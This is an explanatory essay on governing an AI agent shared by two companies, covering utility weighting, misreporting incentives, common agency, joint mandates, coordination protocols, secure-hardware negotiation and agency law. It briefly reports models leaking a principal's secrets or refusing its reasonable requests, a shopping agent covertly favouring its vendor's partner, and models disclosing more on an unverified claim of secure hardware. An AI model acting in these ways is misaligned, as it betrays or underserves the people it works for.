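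## Weighing the goals of two organisations in one agent

Access rules and information labels exclude some actions but usually leave several open, and Alder and Birch may prefer different ones. Suppose their joint agent must plan Birch's parts deliveries for next quarter. Birch could deliver whenever Alder orders, once a week or once a month. Frequent deliveries save Alder storage space, while large batches suit Birch's factory. Each company scores the plans, with 0 meaning that a plan is no better for it than having no plan. Economists call these scores *utilities*.

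| Plan | Value to Alder | Value to Birch |
|---|---|---|
| On demand | 10 | 0 |
| Weekly | 6 | 6 |
| Monthly | 0 | 10 |

### Efficient plans and weighted sums

A plan is *Pareto-efficient* if no other plan would be better for one company without being worse for the other. All three plans are efficient. A fortnightly plan worth 5 to each company would not be, because both would do better with weekly deliveries. Neither company has a reason to want an inefficient plan, but the agent cannot choose among the three by efficiency alone.

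The agent can choose by giving each company a weight and picking the plan with the highest weighted total. If Alder's weight is *w* and Birch's is 1 − *w*, the totals are:

- **On demand:** 10*w*
- **Weekly:** 6*w* + 6(1 − *w*) = 6
- **Monthly:** 10(1 − *w*)

With equal weights, weekly deliveries total 6 and the other two options total 5 each, so the agent chooses weekly deliveries. It chooses on-demand deliveries if Alder's weight is above 0.6 and monthly ones if it is below 0.4. The companies don't have to agree on an exact weight, because any value between 0.4 and 0.6 leads to weekly deliveries. But raising Alder's weight slightly above 0.6 switches the plan to on-demand deliveries, which lowers Birch's score from 6 to 0.

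*Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) explains that if two principals have the same beliefs about what will happen, an efficient agent must act as though it were maximising a weighted sum of their utilities, for some pair of weights. This is a version of a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi.

In the geometric proof, each plan is a point whose coordinates are its value to Alder and its value to Birch. If the agent may also choose between plans by lottery, it can reach, on average, any point on the line between two plans, so the reachable points form a shape with no dents. At any efficient point on its edge, a straight line can touch the shape without cutting into it, and the line's slope gives the weights.

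Allowing lotteries is an important assumption. Suppose weekly deliveries were worth only 4 to each company. No choice of weights would then make them the best plan, because one of the other plans would always have a weighted score of at least 5. Tossing a coin between the other two plans would give each company 5 on average, so weekly deliveries would no longer be efficient once lotteries were allowed. A company that would prefer a certain 4 to an even chance of 10 or 0 should score the plans differently, since the scores are meant to reflect its attitude to risk.

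Alder and Birch should make the secrecy of their price limits a fixed rule instead of a term in the weighted sum, so that no weight can override it. The exclusions in the Muses-Bench formula work the same way.

### Who sets the weights, and in what units

The theorem establishes that suitable weights exist, but not what they should be. The companies could fix them in a contract. If they don't, the weights may depend on how a programmer worded the agent's instructions, or on how the model learned to compromise during training. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a survey, describes conflicts between principals as partly a governance choice about whose interests take precedence. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) adds that a system can perform almost perfectly and still be misaligned because it serves one group of principals at the expense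 of others. For example, an agent that gave Alder a weight of 0.7 might organise on-demand deliveries flawlessly without benefiting Birch at all.

Equal weights mean little unless the two companies' scores are comparable. Suppose Birch scores the same plans 0, 60 and 100. Its preferences haven't changed, but with equal weights the totals are now 5, 33 and 50, so the agent chooses monthly deliveries.

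Money is a natural common unit for two businesses. If each point is worth 1,000 euros to either company, weekly deliveries produce the highest total, 12,000 euros. But adding up euros favours the company with more at stake, and the other may object unless it receives compensation.

*Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020), a study of robots that serve several people, assumes in part of its analysis that each person's utilities add up to the same total. Rescaling the scores to fit this assumption changes nothing in the delivery example, because both companies' scores already add up to 16. But suppose somebody adds a quarterly plan worth 0 to Alder and 9 to Birch. Birch's scores now add up to 25, so each of them counts for less after rescaling. With both totals set to 1, on-demand deliveries score 0.625 and weekly ones 0.375 + 0.24 = 0.615. Adding a plan that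 Birch likes therefore makes the agent switch to on-demand deliveries, Alder's favourite.

### When the companies make different predictions

Fixed weights stop being efficient when the principals disagree about the future. Suppose the agent can wait to see whether demand for Alder's machines is high before it chooses a plan. Alder thinks the chance of high demand is 0.8, and Birch thinks it is 0.3. For simplicity, demand does not affect how much either company values each plan.

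The companies could tell the agent to choose on-demand deliveries if demand is high and monthly ones if it is low, which is in effect a bet on demand. Alder would expect 0.8 × 10 = 8 points from this arrangement and Birch 0.7 × 10 = 7, so both prefer it to the 6 they would get from weekly deliveries.

Critch and Russell prove that an efficient agent has to settle such bets by shifting its weights towards whoever predicted its observations better. After each observation, Alder's new weight is:

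*w*ₐ*P*ₐ / (*w*ₐ*P*ₐ + *w*ᵦ*P*ᵦ)

Here *w*ₐ and *w*ᵦ are the original weights of Alder and Birch, and *P*ₐ and *P*ᵦ are the probabilities each company assigned in advance to what the agent has since observed. If the weights start equal and demand is high, Alder's weight becomes (0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3), or about 0.73, and Birch's falls to about 0.27. Alder's weight is above 0.6, so the agent chooses on-demand deliveries. If demand is low, Birch's weight rises to about 0.78 and the agent chooses monthly deliveries. The agent also uses each company's own beliefs to estimate how well a plan will serve that company.

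The formula resembles the usual rule for updating beliefs on evidence. The agent acts as if a hidden coin toss at the start had decided whether Alder's or Birch's picture of the world was true, and only that company's goals counted. Each observation is then evidence about how the coin landed. If the companies share beliefs, no observation favours either side, and the weights stay fixed, as in Harsanyi's theorem.

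Early mistakes can have lasting effects. Suppose the agent chooses a plan every month and each company repeats its forecast. After two months of high demand, Alder's weight is 0.88. A month of low demand reduces it only to 0.67, so Birch gets nothing from that month's plan even though its forecast was right. If Birch had said that high demand was impossible, a single month of high demand would have cut its weight to zero permanently.

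### Would the losing company keep to the bargain?

Birch agreed to the bet because it expected 7 points. Once demand turns out to be high, Birch gets 0, which is no better than having no plan. It then has good reason to demand weekly deliveries, switch the agent off or tell its factory to ignore the schedule. Critch and Russell acknowledge that their approach depends on the principals remaining willing to uphold the contract after its implicit bets are settled. Their model also leaves out any control principals keep over the running agent, whereas Birch would still control its own factory.

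The companies could limit how far the weights can move. For example, if neither weight could rise above 0.6, Birch would never have to accept less than the weekly plan, provided the agent settled ties in favour of weekly deliveries. But the companies would give up the expected gains from the bet.

Birch should also ask why Alder is so confident. Alder sells the machines, so it probably knows more about demand than Birch does. Critch and Russell assume that each principal knows what the other believes and doesn't want to change its own beliefs as a result. If Birch instead raised its estimate to 0.7 after learning Alder's, it would expect only 3 points from the bet and would refuse it.

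Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2014), in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, object on more basic grounds to counting such bets as improvements. Trade based on different tastes is generally desirable because tastes cannot be wrong, but trade based on incompatible beliefs may mean that somebody is mistaken. They would count a change as an improvement only if everyone prefers it and a single set of beliefs could justify everyone's preference. The delivery bet fails this test because Alder gains only if the chance of high demand is above 60%, and Birch only if it is below 40%. Gayer, Gilboa and colleagues, in *Pareto efficiency with different beliefs*, propose a stricter test, in which everyone must prefer the change under every person's beliefs.

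The objection has some force here, because the bet always produces 10 points in total while the weekly plan produces 12. Companies can still choose to bet, as they do when they sign a fixed-price contract while expecting different costs. But they should do so knowingly, and an agent should not settle bets they did not know they had made.

*Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making* (Desai, Critch and Russell, 2018) developed the theorem further and tested a simple agent in a simple simulated environment. The test demonstrates the method on a small scale, but a language model given two companies' forecasts in prose might not follow the formula.

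### Reasons to misreport

An agent that weighs goals has to find out what they are, and each company can gain by misleading it. Suppose Alder reports a 0.5 probability of high demand but believes it is 0.8. If demand is high, Alder's weight rises to 0.625 and it still gets on-demand deliveries. If demand is low, its weight falls only to 0.42, so it gets weekly deliveries instead of monthly ones. Alder now expects 9.2 points instead of 8. By its own forecast, Birch can expect only 4.2, less than it would get from weekly deliveries under fixed weights.

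Companies can also misreport their values. Suppose the agent gives them equal weights and rescales each company's scores to add up to 1, as Fickinger and colleagues assume. Alder could claim to care only about on-demand deliveries, and Birch only about monthly ones. The table shows the true value of the result to Alder and then to Birch, if the agent settles ties by tossing a coin.

| | Birch is honest | Birch claims to want only monthly deliveries |
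|---|---|---|
| **Alder is honest** | 6, 6 | 0, 10 |
| **Alder claims to want only on-demand deliveries** | 10, 0 | 5, 5 on average |

Each company does better by exaggerating, whatever the other does. If both exaggerate, however, both do worse than if they had been honest.

Fickinger and colleagues study this problem in *assistance games*, where a robot acts for people and has to learn from their behaviour what they want. If the robot serves only one person, that person wants it to learn correctly, but if it serves several, each may try to mislead it. The researchers apply a theorem by the philosopher Allan Gibbard to cases where people may have any preferences and their demonstrations matter little in themselves. In these cases, a method that uses no lottery and that nobody can manipulate must either limit the outcomes to two or let one person choose. Alder and Birch could limit the outcomes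 to two by removing the weekly plan, but they need that plan as a compromise.

The agent could also toss a coin and let the winner choose, which gives neither company a reason to lie. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) uses this method, called random dictatorship, as its main example of a manipulation-proof way to combine preferences. The coin toss would give Alder and Birch an average of 5 points each, compared with 6 each from weekly deliveries.

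In an experiment, Fickinger and colleagues had a simulated robot infer a common goal from the routes two simulated people took across a small grid. When the two had sharply different goals, one could influence the robot by taking a route they would not otherwise have chosen. When their goals overlapped more, the honest route was best. A follow-up by Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020), also titled *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, shows that a computer can work out the misleading route quickly, so the difficulty of the calculation does not protect against this kind of manipulation.

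Giving participants something to lose by being dishonest can help. The follow-up considers three voters choosing among three options by simple majority, with ties broken at random. A third of the possible preferences give a voter a reason to take the others' votes into account. The share falls to a ninth if voters also personally receive whatever they vote for and care about this as much as the group's decision. Similarly, the joint agent could learn Alder's priorities from its actual orders. If on-demand deliveries cost extra, Alder would have to pay to exaggerate their importance through its orders, whereas it can type "only on-demand deliveries matter" into a prompt for free.

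An agent that learns by watching what people choose would never learn that Alder and Birch are both fairly happy with weekly deliveries, because Alder would always choose on-demand ones and Birch monthly ones. Fickinger and colleagues suggest granting each person's choice only the first time they make it, which encourages them to reveal their second choice next. This might work for a trial period, but hardly for a one-off decision.

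*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) finds similar problems when developers train a model on several people's judgements of its answers. In the worst case, one dishonest person can make the result of an existing training method almost arbitrarily bad. But any method that removes the incentive to lie may achieve as little as 1/*k* of the best possible total benefit for *k* people, or half for two. The coin toss between Alder and Birch produces 10 of the 12 available points, which is better than this worst case.

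One partial remedy uses the median of people's estimated preferences, which one extreme report cannot move far when there are many others. The method requires extra assumptions about the available choices, and its guarantees improve with more people and more data. It doesn't offer the same protection when an agent serves only two companies, because there is no majority of other reports to offset an exaggerated one.

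### Several principals paying one agent

The economics paper *Common Agency* (Bernheim and Whinston, 1986) analyses a related problem among people, in which several principals independently offer rewards to one agent. For example, a sales agent may represent several manufacturers that each want more of the agent's time. The manufacturers can see the sales but not how hard the agent worked.

The principals' combined payments induce the agent's action at the lowest possible cost, whatever that action is. Otherwise, one principal could use its own offer to cancel out the others' and substitute a cheaper package. But the action may still be the wrong one. If the agent dislikes both hard work and risk, the principals generally get too little effort, because each bears the full cost of encouraging more but receives only a share of the benefit, effectively half when there are two principals.

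This inefficiency disappears if the agent dislikes risk but does not care which action it takes. Software may meet this condition because it does not get tired, but the theorem also assumes that the agent responds to payment. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) points out that a contract is an incentive only if the agent's policy can act on it. The paper proposes measuring how much an AI agent's behaviour responds to a contract, and treats continued memory and reputation as possible incentives. An ordinary language model that reads "Birch will pay you a bonus" receives nothing, although the sentence might still influence its answer.

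*Menu Auctions, Resource Allocation, and Economic Influence* (Bernheim and Whinston, 1986) examines a case in which the principals know one another's values and can see what the agent chooses. Each principal offers a payment for every possible action, and the agent takes the action with the highest total payment. The paper focuses on "truthful" offers, in which the payments differ between actions by as much as the principal's own values do, except that no payment can fall below zero. With such offers, the agent chooses an action that produces the greatest total benefit.

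If the joint agent had no preference of its own among the delivery plans, the companies' truthful offers would be as follows.

| Plan | Alder offers | Birch offers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| On demand | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| Weekly | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| Monthly | 0 | 8 | 8 |

The totals are equal, and in equilibrium the agent chooses weekly deliveries. That plan is worth 6 to each company, and each pays 4, so each keeps 2. If Alder offered less for weekly deliveries, the agent would take Birch's 8 for monthly ones. The agent collects 8 of the 12 points, and it would collect more if the companies' interests conflicted more sharply.

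With a software agent, the payments would presumably go to whoever sells or runs it. A vendor that sold priority in a joint agent would profit from its customers' disagreements. Alder and Birch would be much better off agreeing on weekly deliveries themselves and keeping all 12 points.

Bernheim and Whinston also show how weights can arise when nobody sets them. If Alder can reward the agent twice as effectively as Birch for the same cost, the agent acts as though Alder's goals counted double. The plans then score 20, 18 and 10, and Alder gets on-demand deliveries. An AI agent might similarly come to favour the company whose staff rate its answers more often, if the developer trains it on those ratings.

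In *Common Agency*, Bernheim and Whinston suggest that the principals deal with the agent only through an intermediary. This could work for software even without payments. Alder and Birch could make all changes to the agent's goals through one form they control jointly, and prevent either company from adding instructions privately.

Later work shows how much depends on the details. *Decomposing Common Agency* (2026) gives an example in which each principal's best arrangement relies on the agent settling ties in that principal's favour. The agent cannot do this for all of them, so the arrangements cannot work together. *Contracts with Cooperating Principals* (Bhaskar, Pyne and Saxena, 2026) studies principals who share what they observe and pay the agent jointly. The agent can act differently for each principal, so they do not have to compete over a single action. Sharing can greatly increase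 their combined benefit and can never reduce it, because they can ignore the extra information. With many identical principals, the pooled results reveal the agent's behaviour so well that the principals can obtain almost all the available benefit.

Pooling information should help with software agents too, even if paying them does not. Alder knows when the parts arrived, and Birch knows what the agent told its factory. The companies could compare these records to find out whether the agent has been favouring one of them.

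## Agreeing terms: joint mandates and separate agents that negotiate

Alder and Birch could settle the likely disputes themselves before an agent starts work, so that it has to do much less of this weighing. They could write one mandate for a joint agent, or each could keep its own agent and have the two agents negotiate.

### What a joint mandate has to fix

A joint mandate replaces two sets of standing instructions with one text that both companies have approved. The software should load it as the only text at operator level. Alder and Birch might sign terms like these:

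1. **Purposes.** The agent may answer questions about orders, deliveries and faults, and draft documents for the project. It may run the agreed price check once per negotiation, but may not discuss either company's price limit.
2. **Reserved matters.** Only a Birch manager may confirm a delivery date. Until then, the agent may give the scheduled date if it adds that Birch has not confirmed it. Only an Alder manager may release Alder's drawings outside the project.
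3. **Records.** The agent deletes Alder's drawings after 30 days. It sends order confirmations and test reports to Birch, which keeps them for three years.
4. **Clashes.** If the companies' rules conflict on anything else, the agent does whatever is easiest to reverse and tells both companies at once.
5. **Escalation.** One named person from each company then has two working days to agree. If they fail, an arbiter whom both companies have chosen decides within ten days.
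6. **Changes.** A new instruction takes effect when a named person at each company has approved the same wording. Either company may suspend the agent on its own.
7. **Visibility.** Both companies may read every instruction. Neither may read the other's files or its private conversations with the agent.
8. **Logs.** The software records each request, who made it, which term the agent applied and what it did. Each company gets a copy without the other's confidential material.
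9. **Liability.** Birch pays if it misses a date that its manager confirmed. Alder pays if it relies on an unconfirmed date. The companies share the cost of the agent's own mistakes equally.
10. **End of the project.** Each company receives the records that the mandate entitles it to. Whoever hosts the agent then erases its memory within 30 days and may not reuse it for another customer.

Suppose the Alder engineer now asks when the next batch will arrive. The agent may answer because the question is about a delivery. Birch's schedule shows 14 March, but the log contains no confirmation, so the agent gives the date as unconfirmed and asks a Birch manager to confirm it. If the manager does, the agent promises 14 March and records who approved it. If the manager knows a machine has broken down and replies "17 March", the agent passes that on. If nobody replies, the date stays unconfirmed.

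If the crane company needs an answer in ten minutes, the mandate can't ensure that a manager replies in time, but Alder's planner can see from it who is taking the risk. Alder pays for an idle crane if the planner books it now, and Birch pays if the planner waits for a confirmation and the batch is still late. The terms also set no deadline for the manager's reply. Alder would probably want one, perhaps an hour during the working day.

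The term on clashes also affects how hard each company bargains. In any new dispute about retention, the agent would keep the files until the dispute was settled, so Birch would have little reason to hurry, though the arbiter's deadline limits this advantage.

Ordinary code should enforce some of these terms, so that they don't depend on the model obeying them. The code can withhold the word "confirmed" until a manager has pressed a button, reject instructions without two approvals, and write the log. Other terms need a contract that a court could enforce, which should include a choice-of-law clause and each company's consent to the agent also serving the other.

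### How MPAC coordinates separate agents

Separate agents can start work sooner, because each follows its own company's instructions. But they may try to do incompatible things. MPAC, the set of rules that Qian, Fang and Li proposed, gives them a procedure for this. It relies on a program called a coordinator, which receives the agents' messages and puts their changes in order. If Alder's and Birch's agents shared a project folder, the procedure would work like this:

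1. **Joining.** Each agent identifies itself, and the coordinator gives it only the roles that the session's policy allows. An agent cannot appoint itself arbiter.
2. **Declaring an intention.** Before acting, an agent announces its aim, the files or other resources it will touch, its priority and how long the announcement lasts. On day 31, Alder's agent announces that it will delete the project files. Birch's agent has already announced that it will archive them.
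3. **Detecting a conflict.** The coordinator compares the two lists of resources, finds the same files on both and sends the agents a report. The report gives the type of conflict, its severity and who is involved.
4. **Responding.** Each agent accepts or disputes the report and can give its reasons.
5. **Settling or escalating.** A participant with the role of owner, or an arbiter, can settle the conflict. If the agents remain stuck, one of them can escalate it to a designated arbiter, whose decision is binding. The coordinator rejects decisions from anyone without the necessary authority.
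6. **Acting.** For work between organisations, Qian and colleagues recommend that an agent propose each change and wait for the coordinator's authorisation. After making the change, the agent reports it with digital fingerprints of the files before and after. The coordinator can then reject work based on an outdated version.

If nobody settles the conflict in time, the coordinator freezes the disputed files and rejects further changes to them. This prevents one agent from winning by acting quickly, but it also prevents deletion, so it again favours Birch. MPAC can bring the retention dispute to a person's attention, but that person still has to decide whether 30 days or three years should prevail.

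The coordinator may also miss a conflict. The protocol's categories of conflict include contradictory goals, policy violations and disputes over authority, but Qian and colleagues' own coordinator finds overlaps by comparing the resources that agents declare. Suppose Birch's agent announces that it will send a forecast, and Alder's that it will book a crane. Their declared resources don't overlap, so the coordinator detects no conflict, even if Alder's agent has mistaken the forecast for a promise.

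Qian and colleagues tested MPAC in seven demonstrations with agents running on Claude. In one, two coding agents planned to change the same login files, one to fix a security flaw and the other to remove duplicated code. When the researchers asked each agent separately what to do, both said that the security fix should go first. In another demonstration, two agents disputed a conflict and a third arbitrated. These tests show that the messages work, but they provide less evidence about commercial disputes, because both coding agents shared the goal of a working program, whereas Alder and Birch want different prices.

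The researchers also timed three agents reviewing connected parts of a software change. The review took 131.76 seconds when the agents took turns and 27.38 seconds when they worked in parallel under MPAC. The total time they spent waiting for one another or redoing work fell from 68.65 to 3.02 seconds. The time they spent on decisions changed little, from 63.11 to 57.13 seconds. Qian and colleagues stress that this was a single run. Some of the gain must also come from working in parallel, and a comparison with three parallel agents that did not use MPAC would have shown how much the protocol contributed.

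Alder and Birch would also have to decide who runs the coordinator. Qian and colleagues assume that the coordinator is honest, and their software has no backup coordinator. If Birch ran it, Alder would have to trust Birch to report conflicts fairly. Even an honest coordinator could reveal too much by passing on announcements. If Alder's agent announced that it would ask another supplier for a quote, Birch would learn that it had a competitor.

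### What Agent2Agent and identity standards provide

Agents from different companies also need a common way to exchange requests and prove whom they work for. Google developed the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) for exchanging requests, and the Linux Foundation now runs it. The foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (2026) reports that the number of supporting organisations grew from about 50 to more than 150 in a year.

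Under A2A, Birch's agent publishes a card that describes what the agent can do and how to log in. Birch can sign the card so that others can check it is genuine. Alder's agent can then send a task, such as "confirm the next delivery date", and Birch's agent decides under Birch's own policies whether to carry it out.

The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* lets an agent pause a task when it needs authorisation and pass the request back to whoever set the task. For the delivery date, the request would go to Alder's agent, which set the task, but only Birch can approve the date. Birch's agent should ask its own manager directly, which the specification also allows.

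A2A does not define what an approval covers, how long it lasts or how to revoke it, as AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026) points out. AGNTCY offers its own identity service for agents, so it has an interest in filling that gap, but it is right about A2A. If a manager approves 14 March and the factory then changes its schedule, A2A has no rule for whether the approval still stands, so Alder and Birch would have to write one.

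Qian and colleagues argue that A2A assumes one principal who controls every agent, while the Linux Foundation presents it as a standard for work across organisations. Both descriptions are partly right. Alder's agent can call Birch's, but A2A has no procedure for cases where both companies' rules apply and conflict.

Work on agent identity mostly addresses a narrower problem. *Cross-Domain AuthZ Information sharing for Agents*, by Diaconu, Yannuzzi and colleagues, is a draft proposal for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards. In one example, a manufacturer's agent checks stock at several suppliers, as Alder's might, and each supplier has to verify the agent without registering it by hand. The draft proposes credentials that the agent's own company issues and any supplier can check. If the agent delegates work to another agent, it can pass on no more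 authority than it has.

Another example in the draft comes closer to a clash of policies. A financial agent in the EU asks an American partner for data and presents a credential showing that it complies with EU privacy law. The American company still has to decide whether this satisfies its own rules, and the draft does not make the two sets of rules equivalent.

Official work in the United States is at an early stage. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) proposed a project at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to show how existing identity standards could apply to agents. The project would start with agents inside enterprises and leave external agents from untrusted sources for later. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026) reports more than 600 formal responses to the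 proposal.

*Identity Management for Agentic AI*, by South, Nagabhushanaradhya and colleagues, discusses trust between organisations and agents that act for several users. They wrote it for the OpenID Foundation, which develops login standards. According to The Paypers' *OpenID Foundation warns of security flaws in AI agent identity*, the foundation considers current systems adequate for simple uses within one organisation but not for complex work between organisations.

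Such standards could let Alder check that "14 March" came from an agent Birch had authorised to confirm dates. They do not appear to include a rule for choosing between Alder's policy and Birch's.

### NDAI agreements

It can be unsafe for either agent to reveal its price limit, even if it knows exactly whom it is dealing with. *NDAI Agreements* (Stephenson, Miller and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way for two agents to share secrets without their principals learning them. The name plays on NDA, short for non-disclosure agreement.

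Their model concerns an inventor who needs money from an investor. The investor will not pay without seeing the invention, but could use it for free after seeing it. The inventor therefore reveals nothing, and both lose a profitable deal. To avoid this, they send their agents into a *trusted execution environment*, a protected area of a processor that should keep programs and data hidden even from the computer's owner. The negotiation then has four steps:

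1. The investor gives its agent a maximum budget, and the inventor gives its agent the invention.
2. The inventor's agent shows the invention to the investor's agent, and they bargain over a price.
3. If both agents accept, the program releases the invention to the investor and the payment to the inventor.
4. If either declines, the program deletes everything.

In the model, the agents divide the extra value of a deal equally. Suppose an invention is worth 100,000 euros with investment, and the inventor could earn 40,000 without it. The deal adds 60,000, so the inventor receives 70,000 and the investor keeps 30,000.

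This result depends on both parties choosing to take part, on agents that can judge the invention and pursue their principals' interests, and on secure hardware. Stephenson and colleagues show that the arrangement can tolerate some mistakes by the agents, because the budget limits how much the investor's agent can overpay and the inventor's agent can refuse a low offer. In one calculation, the investor expected to gain until payment errors reached 0.6, on a scale where the most valuable invention is worth 1. Without the budget limit, the expected gain disappeared at 0.4.

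The hardware is a more serious concern, because attackers sometimes find ways into these protected areas. Stephenson and colleagues suggest splitting the secret among several hardware providers, so that a certain number of them would have to collude to steal it. The secret is then safe only if the providers expect to gain no more from stealing it than they expect to lose in penalties. If the secret is too valuable to meet that condition, the inventor should reveal only part of it.

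Alder and Birch could use the same design to negotiate their price. If no deal were possible, neither would learn the other's exact limit. But if their agents agreed on the midpoint, 91 euros, each company could work out the other's limit from the price and its own limit. That hardly matters to an inventor who sells once, but Alder and Birch will negotiate again next year. The program could reveal less by choosing a price at random between 82 and 100 euros. From a price of 91, Alder would then learn little more than that Birch's minimum is no higher than 91.

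Secure hardware also can't ensure that the companies tell their agents the truth. An investor's agent can examine an invention, but Alder's agent can't check whether 82 euros is really Birch's minimum.

*Security awareness in LLM agents* (Bottazzi and Park, 2026) tested whether language models behave differently when they have this protection. Ten models played an inventor's agent answering a buyer's question. The study varied what the prompt said about secure hardware and whether a tool reported that the hardware had passed a security check. Another model scored how much of the invention each reply disclosed, from 0 (nothing) to 1 (everything).

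| Information given to the agent | Average disclosure |
|---|---|
| There is no secure hardware | 0.303 |
| There is secure hardware, with no check available | 0.445 |
| There is secure hardware, and it passed the check | 0.468 |
| There is secure hardware, but it failed the check | 0.091 |

All ten models disclosed less after a failed check than when they had only the claim. A passed check had mixed effects. Claude Sonnet 4.6's score rose from 0.237 to 0.640, but GPT-4o's fell by 0.531. Bottazzi and Park began studying this question after a trial with the board game Diplomacy, in which models formed fewer and weaker alliances when they could negotiate under NDAI protection.

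The experiment used no real secure hardware, and newer models may judge the evidence better. But an agent is easy to deceive if it shares more merely because somebody claims the hardware is secure. Birch should have ordinary software verify the hardware and release the 82 euros to its agent only if the check succeeds.

### One joint agent or separate agents

The table compares the arrangements for Alder and Birch.

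| | Joint agent | Separate agents | Separate agents in secure hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Loyalty** | Serves both companies, so neither can tell it to take its side | Each serves one company | Each serves one company |
| **Cost** | One system, but a detailed mandate for each partner | Two systems and a shared protocol | Two systems, special hardware and security checks |
| **Speed** | Can compare both companies' data at once | Has to exchange messages | Has to set up and verify the hardware first |
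| **Deadlock** | The mandate's default applies until somebody decides | Either agent can refuse; under MPAC, disputed files freeze | No deal, and the program deletes the discussion |
| **Secrets** | One fault can expose both companies' secrets | Each agent holds mainly its own company's secrets | Only the result comes out, if the hardware is secure |

Loyalty and secrecy are reasons to use separate agents to negotiate the price. Alder should still test its own agent, since Li and Shi found that some models reveal their principal's secrets and others refuse its reasonable requests. Separate agents may give an advantage to the company with the better model. A joint agent avoids that imbalance, though it may favour one company in ways that are hard to notice.

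Cost depends on how many partners a company has. If Alder had ten suppliers, it would need ten joint mandates, whereas one agent of its own could deal with all ten through a common protocol. A joint agent makes more sense for a long project with one partner, where the companies can spread the cost of drafting the mandate over several years.

Speed should rarely decide the choice between a joint agent and separate ones. Coordination delayed the agents in the MPAC test by only about three seconds, while a Birch manager might take an hour to confirm a date. A joint agent's main advantage is that it can notice problems neither company has asked about.

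The experiments offer limited help with this choice because neither compared a joint agent with separate agents on the same dispute. Qian and colleagues' coding agents also had compatible aims, and Bottazzi and Park measured one side's reply rather than a complete negotiation.

Alder and Birch could use separate agents to negotiate the price and a joint agent, with access only to schedules and shared project files, to handle deliveries. Even if they used separate agents for everything, they would still need to agree on who can confirm a date, who pays for an idle crane and who decides when the agents cannot. They could therefore write down those terms before choosing any software.

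## Legal duties owed to each organisation and to third parties

Alder and Birch can write many of their duties to each other into a mandate. The law adds others, some of which the companies cannot sign away. None of these duties falls on the agent itself, because an AI system is not a legal agent. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) quotes an official comment to the Restatement of Agency under which a computer program "is not capable of acting as a principal or an agent". The comment treats programs as instruments of the people who use them, but its words "at present" leave room for a different rule later. If the joint agent wrongly promises 14 March, anyone it misleads therefore has to seek a remedy from Birch, Alder or the vendor.

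### A human agent with two principals

Courts have long dealt with people who serve two clients at once, and their rules suggest what the owners of a joint agent should promise each other. Suppose Alder and Birch hire a human broker to do the joint agent's work. Section 3.16 of the American Law Institute's Restatement lets them appoint the broker together, as coprincipals. American courts often follow the Restatement, although it is not a statute and the states' laws differ. The broker's duties to each company would include:

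- **Loyalty (section 8.01):** acting for the company's benefit in everything connected with the work.
- **No adverse party (section 8.03):** not dealing with the company on behalf of an opponent in a connected transaction.
- **Confidentiality (section 8.05):** not using or passing on the company's confidential information for the broker's own purposes or anyone else's.
- **Obedience (section 8.09):** staying within the broker's authority and following the company's lawful instructions.

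Without consent, the broker would breach section 8.03 just by putting Birch's price to Alder. On day 31 the broker could not obey both companies' instructions about a shared file, and section 8.09 has no rule for choosing between them. A human broker could at least resign, since section 3.10 lets an agent renounce its authority at any time.

Section 8.06 allows the companies to consent to conduct that would otherwise be disloyal. The consent must cover a specific transaction, or a type of transaction that they could expect in the ordinary course of the work. A broker who acts for both sides of a deal must also deal fairly and in good faith with each company, and tell each that the broker also acts for the other. The broker must disclose any other fact that would reasonably affect a company's judgment, unless that company already knows it or has indicated that it does not want to know.

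Alder and Birch need that last exception. Birch's minimum of 82 euros would affect Alder's judgment, so the broker's duty to disclose would require revealing it, and its duty of confidentiality would forbid that. The broker can satisfy both duties only if Alder has said that it does not want to know Birch's limit, and Birch has said the same about Alder's. A mandate that keeps both limits secret could record both statements, provided each company understood what it was giving up.

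Other countries have similar rules. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) describes an agent's loyalty as a strong default, even where the law lets the parties depart from it, as in the UK. In Germany, section 181 of the Civil Code generally prevents a representative from making a contract between two principals without permission, unless the contract only performs an existing obligation.

Consent can become a formality. Drouillard argues that the industry standard forms used when Canadian estate agents act for both buyer and seller often produce consent that is neither informed nor real. Alder's and Birch's consent would be equally weak if each just clicked to accept a vendor's terms.

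### What carries over to software

Legal scholars disagree about how far to apply these rules to AI. Kolt cites some who would treat a computer like a human agent when a company uses it in the same way, and others who think the relationship would no longer resemble agency. One compromise would be to apply agency law more readily as software becomes more autonomous. Simon Chesterman, whom Kolt quotes, objects that agency law then stops being useful. A principal is generally not liable for what an agent does beyond its authority, so liability would fall on the software, which cannot pay damages.

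Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, oppose applying agency law directly because software cannot consent to a relationship and is not deterred by the threat of a fine. They would use the law as a specification, a list of harms that engineers should prevent. In some respects engineers can do better than the law. A human agent can hide information from a principal, whereas a developer can make software report what it does, with little room to disobey. Other companies' systems can also refuse an agent's requests.

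Loyalty is harder to build into an agent. In *AI Agents and the Law*, Riedl and Desai describe a shopping agent that has to find an item for less than $500. It finds one for $425 and another for $450, and buys the more expensive one because the company behind the agent has a deal with that seller. The user gets the item within budget, so the agent seems helpful, but a human agent who did this would breach the duty of loyalty. Riedl and Desai want developers to train agents to be loyal to their principal, within the law.

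*Agents Aren't Agents* questions whether an AI agent can give anyone undivided loyalty, because its trainer, host, provider and user all impose rules on it. This is a strong objection to promising a consumer a perfectly loyal assistant, but it matters less for a joint agent, which has two principals by design. Section 8.06 sets a more realistic standard for Alder and Birch, which is good faith, disclosure and fair dealing towards both.

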